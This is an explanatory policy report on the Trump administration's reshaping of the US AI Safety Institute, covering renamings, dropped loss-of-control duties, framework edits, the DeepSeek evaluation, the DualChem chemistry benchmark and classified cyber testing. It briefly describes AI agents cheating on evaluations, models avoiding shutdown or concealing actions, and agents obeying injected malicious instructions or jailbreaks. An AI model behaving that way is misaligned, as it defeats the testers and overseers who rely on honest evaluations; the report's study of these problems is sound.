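The other difference between the lists, the replacement of "AI" with "SI", has nothing to do with the center's work. On 29 September 2026 Trump told every federal agency to write "super intelligence" in its letters, press statements, websites and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not change the legal definition of the technology, exempted old rules, contracts and grants, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. He had first polled his followers on social media, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". By October the State Department was applying the change to emails, speeches and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording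 across all official communications*).

The center's latest name includes "superintelligence," which AI researchers usually use to mean a system far beyond human ability. The name does not mean that the center had turned to the most extreme risks.

Carvao (2025) described the June 2025 renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The renamed institute's duties partly support this description. They now explicitly cover competition with China and no longer include loss of human control, the longest-term risk on the old list. But testing for severe misuse continued.

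### A shorter list of severe risks

The administration also cut the severe-risk agenda when it limited the center to "demonstrable risks", a term that neither the department nor NIST defines in the list.

The word "demonstrable" does not explain why human control is missing. If it meant that the harm has already happened, it would exclude biological attacks with substantial help from AI, yet the department names biosecurity as an example. It could also mean that testers can show the dangerous ability in a laboratory, but then much of the work on human control would qualify too. Testers can check whether a model tries to avoid being switched off, or conceals what it has done, about as well as they can check its knowledge of pathogens. A likelier explanation is Cruz's kind of skepticism, or the subject's association with the people who had run the institute.

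The department gives cyber, biological and chemical risks only as examples, which leaves the center some room to study other risks, and its staff seem to have done so. Their research blog has a post called *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. An AI agent that cheats on a test is doing something its testers did not intend, which is a mild form of the control problem.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, gave the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, the lead on a program to improve the control and interpretability of AI, with the center as a collaborator. In June 2026 Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. It required the systems that security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

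NIST's cybersecurity staff held a workshop on handling AI incidents for more than 400 people on 14 May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report examines harms including those from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". The staff plan to update the agency's guidelines on responding to incidents.

This is more than Lutnick's list suggests, but the work is spread out, and most of it serves a different purpose from the one in the 2024 vision. Buyers' requirements protect the buyers, and incident response starts after something has gone wrong, which is fine for a malfunctioning customer service agent but no use for an irreversible loss of control. The institute had planned to look for behavior that could lead to such a loss before release, and its successor has no published duty to do so.

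### Editing the framework

The Action Plan gave the administration's most direct instruction on the wider agenda. According to an update note in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House told the agency to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

The effect depends on how literally NIST takes the instruction. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that organizations work through, the instruction plainly covers one heading, Govern 3, on "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Under it, NIST recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, and it counts disciplines, experience and expertise as kinds of diversity alongside demographics. A team testing whether a model can help with weapons needs that mixture as much as a team testing hiring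 software does, and NIST could delete a few words and keep the advice.

Under Measure 2.11, organizations are to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The White House's Action Plan did not name fairness or bias among the references to remove, so an editor who followed it literally would leave the measure in place. On this point the plan was milder than Ted Cruz's 2024 amendment, which would have barred agencies from recommending such evaluations at all.

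Misinformation and climate change are harder to find in the framework. Neither term appears in its executive summary, and the closest entry in the Core on climate is Measure 2.12, which covers the environmental impact of training and running models. Both subjects are much more prominent in the Generative AI Profile, where "information integrity" and "environmental impacts" are two of the twelve risks. The White House may have treated the Profile and the framework as one document, much as Cruz treated the Profile and the institute as one program. If NIST edited only the framework, most of the text the White House objects to would remain.

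NIST had not finished revising the 2023 text by August 2026, more than a year after the plan. The update note still described a revised version as "in progress", and the existing text was online with its section on diversity intact. NIST developed the original through a formal request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. If it is revising the text the same way, even modest cuts will take a long time and be open to public comment.

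Meanwhile, NIST is still expanding the framework. In April 2026, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency released a concept note for a new profile on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". The term "trustworthy AI", which covers the whole wider agenda, therefore survived the change of government. The profile is for organizations such as power companies and water utilities, where reliability and security come first.

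### Ideology in federal purchasing

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump also signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as preventing the government from using AI models "that include ideological biases or social agendas".

The order sets two principles for large language models that agencies buy. A model should be truth-seeking, which includes being accurate about history and science and admitting uncertainty. It should also be ideologically neutral, and Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as his main example of a dogma that developers should keep out. The White House budget office had to turn these principles into contract terms, and NIST and the center had no assigned role.

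A developer that breaks the order's terms can lose its contract, whereas NIST's advice on harmful bias carried no penalty. Republicans had attacked the institute as a regulator in disguise, but the order puts more pressure on what a model may say than anything NIST published under Biden. In its defense, the order covers only what the government itself buys, and a buyer may reasonably refuse a product that lectures its staff. A vendor can also meet much of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions and evaluations behind its model, without passing any test.

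Neutrality has the same weakness as fairness metrics, because assessors can define it differently. If an official asks a model for the case for and against a minimum wage increase, one assessor might call the answer neutral if both sides get equal space, and another if the space matches the weight of the economic evidence. On many subjects accuracy and neutrality will conflict, since an accurate answer will please one party more than the other. NIST's method of letting each organization choose its metric looks weak compared with a contract term, but it did not require a federal official to decide which answer is neutral.

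Ordinary work on bias also faces some risk. A developer who trains a model to stop depicting every doctor as a white man is following the Profile's advice, but a hostile contracting officer could describe that training as encoding a dogma.

### DeepSeek and the testing of opinions

The center published its evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of freely downloadable models, on 30 September 2025. The center was following another instruction in the Action Plan, to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Staff compared three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks of performance, cost, security and political content.

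The security tests resembled the institute's work of 2024. In one, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that derailed them from the user's task. In another, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests that staff made using a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The institute's jailbreaks had worked far more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten months earlier. The tests are only loosely comparable, but American safeguards against well-known jailbreaks had probably improved.

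To test political content, staff asked models questions on which the Chinese government has an official line and counted how often the answers repeated claims that staff considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did this four times as often as the American ones. That ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because 4% against 1% and 80% against 20% would both produce it but would mean very different things to a user.

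This is a content test, in which someone at or near a federal agency decides which political statements are false, and a model scores worse the more of them it makes. Under Biden, NIST listed false and misleading content as a risk and advised companies to look for it in their own systems, which Republicans treated as a step towards censorship. The center went further by grading the answers itself and publishing the scores by company.

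Supporters of the evaluation can point out that a foreign government requiring its companies' models to repeat its position is different from a chatbot making ordinary mistakes, and that a business building on such a model might spread the propaganda without knowing. Many of the claims are also matters of fact, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and judging them does not depend on the choice of baseline. Publishing a score does not restrict anyone's speech.

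These are good arguments, and most of them would also have defended work on misinformation in 2024. A false claim about a vaccine can be as checkable as one about Tiananmen, and NIST had no power to stop anyone from saying anything then either. The government changed whose falsehoods it looked for. With a different list of narratives, the same test would measure agreement with a domestic party's positions. Safeguards such as publishing the questions and having outsiders review the list of false claims would help prevent that, no matter who is in power.

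The evaluations are useful to American companies as well as to their customers. In a June 2026 letter, Republican senator Budd (2026) praised the center for showing the "relative capability" of Chinese models against American ones and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. The center is the industry's main contact in government, so it has some interest in results that favor American models. This concern applies least to the security findings, because others can check them by running a public jailbreak on a downloadable model and counting how often it answers. The center has continued the series with evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, later that year.

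### The consortium without "safety"

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. NIST called this an expansion, and the additions are mostly about promoting AI by investing in AI-enabled science and encouraging the use of American systems. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their research agreements, a little over a year after NIST sent them the version of those agreements without the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness".

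The consortium has six task groups. One is preparing early drafts of testing standards, one is mapping gaps in the science of evaluation, and one is writing templates for documenting models and data. The work of these three groups applies to any kind of risk. NIST is also restarting the group on chemical and biological security, the only one of the six it describes as a revival.

The group whose name suggests the old, wider agenda is Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL). NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. It covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. Bias here means roughly anything that could lead an analyst to a wrong conclusion, and NIST's description does not mention unfair treatment of people.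 It does mention misinformation, a word that the White House wanted removed from the framework but that is apparently acceptable when the aim is to protect government analysts from false statements.

The clearest continuation of the wider agenda is the Annotation for AI Risks and Validity group, which will develop tools for the ARIA program. NIST still describes the program's aim as assessing "risks and impacts". Synthetic content has no group of its own, although the institute had played a larger part in work on it than on any other harm in the wider agenda.

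### Chemistry questions and uplift

In October 2026, the center's work on severe risk produced DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, developed it with the center under a research agreement dating from February 2025, when the institute still had its old name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes a Scale executive as saying that the government had chosen chemistry.

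Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests. DualChem's questions are ones that an honest chemist might ask and a poisoner might too, on subjects such as designing molecules and carrying out a synthesis. Experts wrote them and evaluators with PhDs reviewed them. Scale then ran about 30 leading models and found that

- they were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time;
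- their judgments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'; and
- they usually answered even when they had recognized a question as having a possible harmful use.

The researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such relationship. This is worrying for anyone who relies on refusals as a safeguard, although a model that refused every ambiguous question would be useless to the chemists who ask most of these questions.

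The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. With 600 questions, the standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the gap between 50% and 67% is real. How much it would help a would-be poisoner depends on how mistakes add up. If a novice follows the model's advice through a ten-step procedure with no way of checking it, and each step is independently right half the time, all ten are right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 67%, all ten are right about once in 55 attempts, so a moderate improvement in accuracy makes success almost 19 times as likely. These odds are not forecasts, because real novices can ask again, read a textbook or notice that a step has failed, and real errors are not independent.

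Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training, but this means outsiders must trust the company's account of the test. Scale also has a commercial interest. Its executive said that the company could build such tests "over and over again across any domains" the government cared about. If so, it could build one for discrimination in housing or lending, which civil rights groups had asked NIST for earlier in the year. The obstacle to such a federal benchmark is the choice of subject, since the contract, method and company would stay the same.

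Accuracy scores cannot replace uplift studies, which are the most important measurement in this field. NIST is taking comments on the center's draft guidance for these studies until 22 February 2027, so the government will not have final guidance before then, while developers keep releasing models.

### Who controls the tests

In 2023 Biden asked NIST to lead the work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. On 2 June 2026 Trump gave the most sensitive part of that work to other agencies. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered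 frontier models". The lead agencies must consult several offices, including Commerce, which acts through the director of NIST.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares the final order with a draft from May. It shows that the White House added the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation just before Trump signed. It also shows that the draft would have let the government have a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final limit is 30.

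Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a license or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or if the NSA draws the definition narrowly. It also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The government was therefore willing to compel a developer in one case while calling its general policy voluntary.

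The order covers cyberattacks but not biological or chemical weapons. Under the published arrangements, those fall largely to the center, whose duties limit it to "unclassified evaluations". This division is defensible because the NSA has far more expertise in cyberattacks than NIST, and a detailed public account of what a model can break into would interest attackers.

The institute's 2024 reports let readers check the scores against the methods, but nobody outside the government can do that with a classified benchmark. Developers will see the assessments only "as appropriate".

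The center itself may also have become secretive. Budd wrote his letter on 26 June in response to reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the White House to let it publish "to the extent possible" and argued that open findings help the whole field. The center later announced an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released only ten days before the letter, so it did not go completely silent. If the center could publish freely on Chinese models but only with difficulty on American ones, the public would get a lopsided picture, even if each report was good.

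In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help run the center. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. When Reuters published, the three officials had not been named and the plan had not been confirmed.

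If the plan goes ahead, it will strengthen the severe-risk agenda in one way, because officials close to the president can get a finding acted on in a day. It will also weaken the reason for putting the work in NIST, whose reputation depends on its distance from politics. Conservatives who wanted NIST out of AI evaluation in 2024 had feared the same damage to its reputation, but they expected the institute's supporters to cause it.

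### The House bill of June 2026

Congress has tried again to establish the office in law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, who had also sponsored the 2024 version. The bill would rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill includes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress appropriated for 2026.

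Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and ending the limit on how many technical experts the center could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. In 2024 the committee's chairman had refused to remove a $10 million cap. Two years later Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, was asking for ten times that amount for a center with a narrower job, and the new chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported an increase. Republican support for more funding grew partly because models had become far more capable, and partly because the narrower agenda had removed the subjects the party was most likely to object to.

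The committee advanced some of the wider agenda on the same day in separate bills. One would direct NIST to support research and standards for tracing the origin of digital content, which had been much of the institute's work on synthetic content. Another would have NIST improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use, although the White House had told the agency to remove climate change from its framework.

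The committee was willing to have NIST measure energy and water use under the energy bill, but apparently much less willing to have it study the effects on surrounding communities. Luz Rivas, a Democrat, wanted to add such a study. She said the majority had threatened to withdraw the whole bill if she offered her amendment, and she did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee would consider every idea.

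### The British comparison

Britain had made a similar change earlier and more quietly. When the government announced its institute's new name on 14 February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

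Both governments therefore dropped bias from their testers' work within four months of each other, and both kept weapons and cyberattacks. The British government also set up a team with the Home Office, its interior ministry, to study criminal misuse, with AI-made images of child abuse as an early subject. Elizabeth Kelly had singled out the same harm when she defended the American institute's breadth, but it is missing from the list of duties that Lutnick gave her successors. A government can evidently choose to treat this harm as a security matter, because the offenders are criminals and the output is illegal.

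The British institute also kept human control of AI within its scope, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. A narrower focus on security did not require dropping work on human control, and the American decision to leave it out of the center's duties was a separate choice.

The American center now has a broader remit on political speech than the British institute. The British government excluded freedom of speech from its institute's work, while the US government asked its center to measure how often a chatbot repeats a foreign government's opinions.
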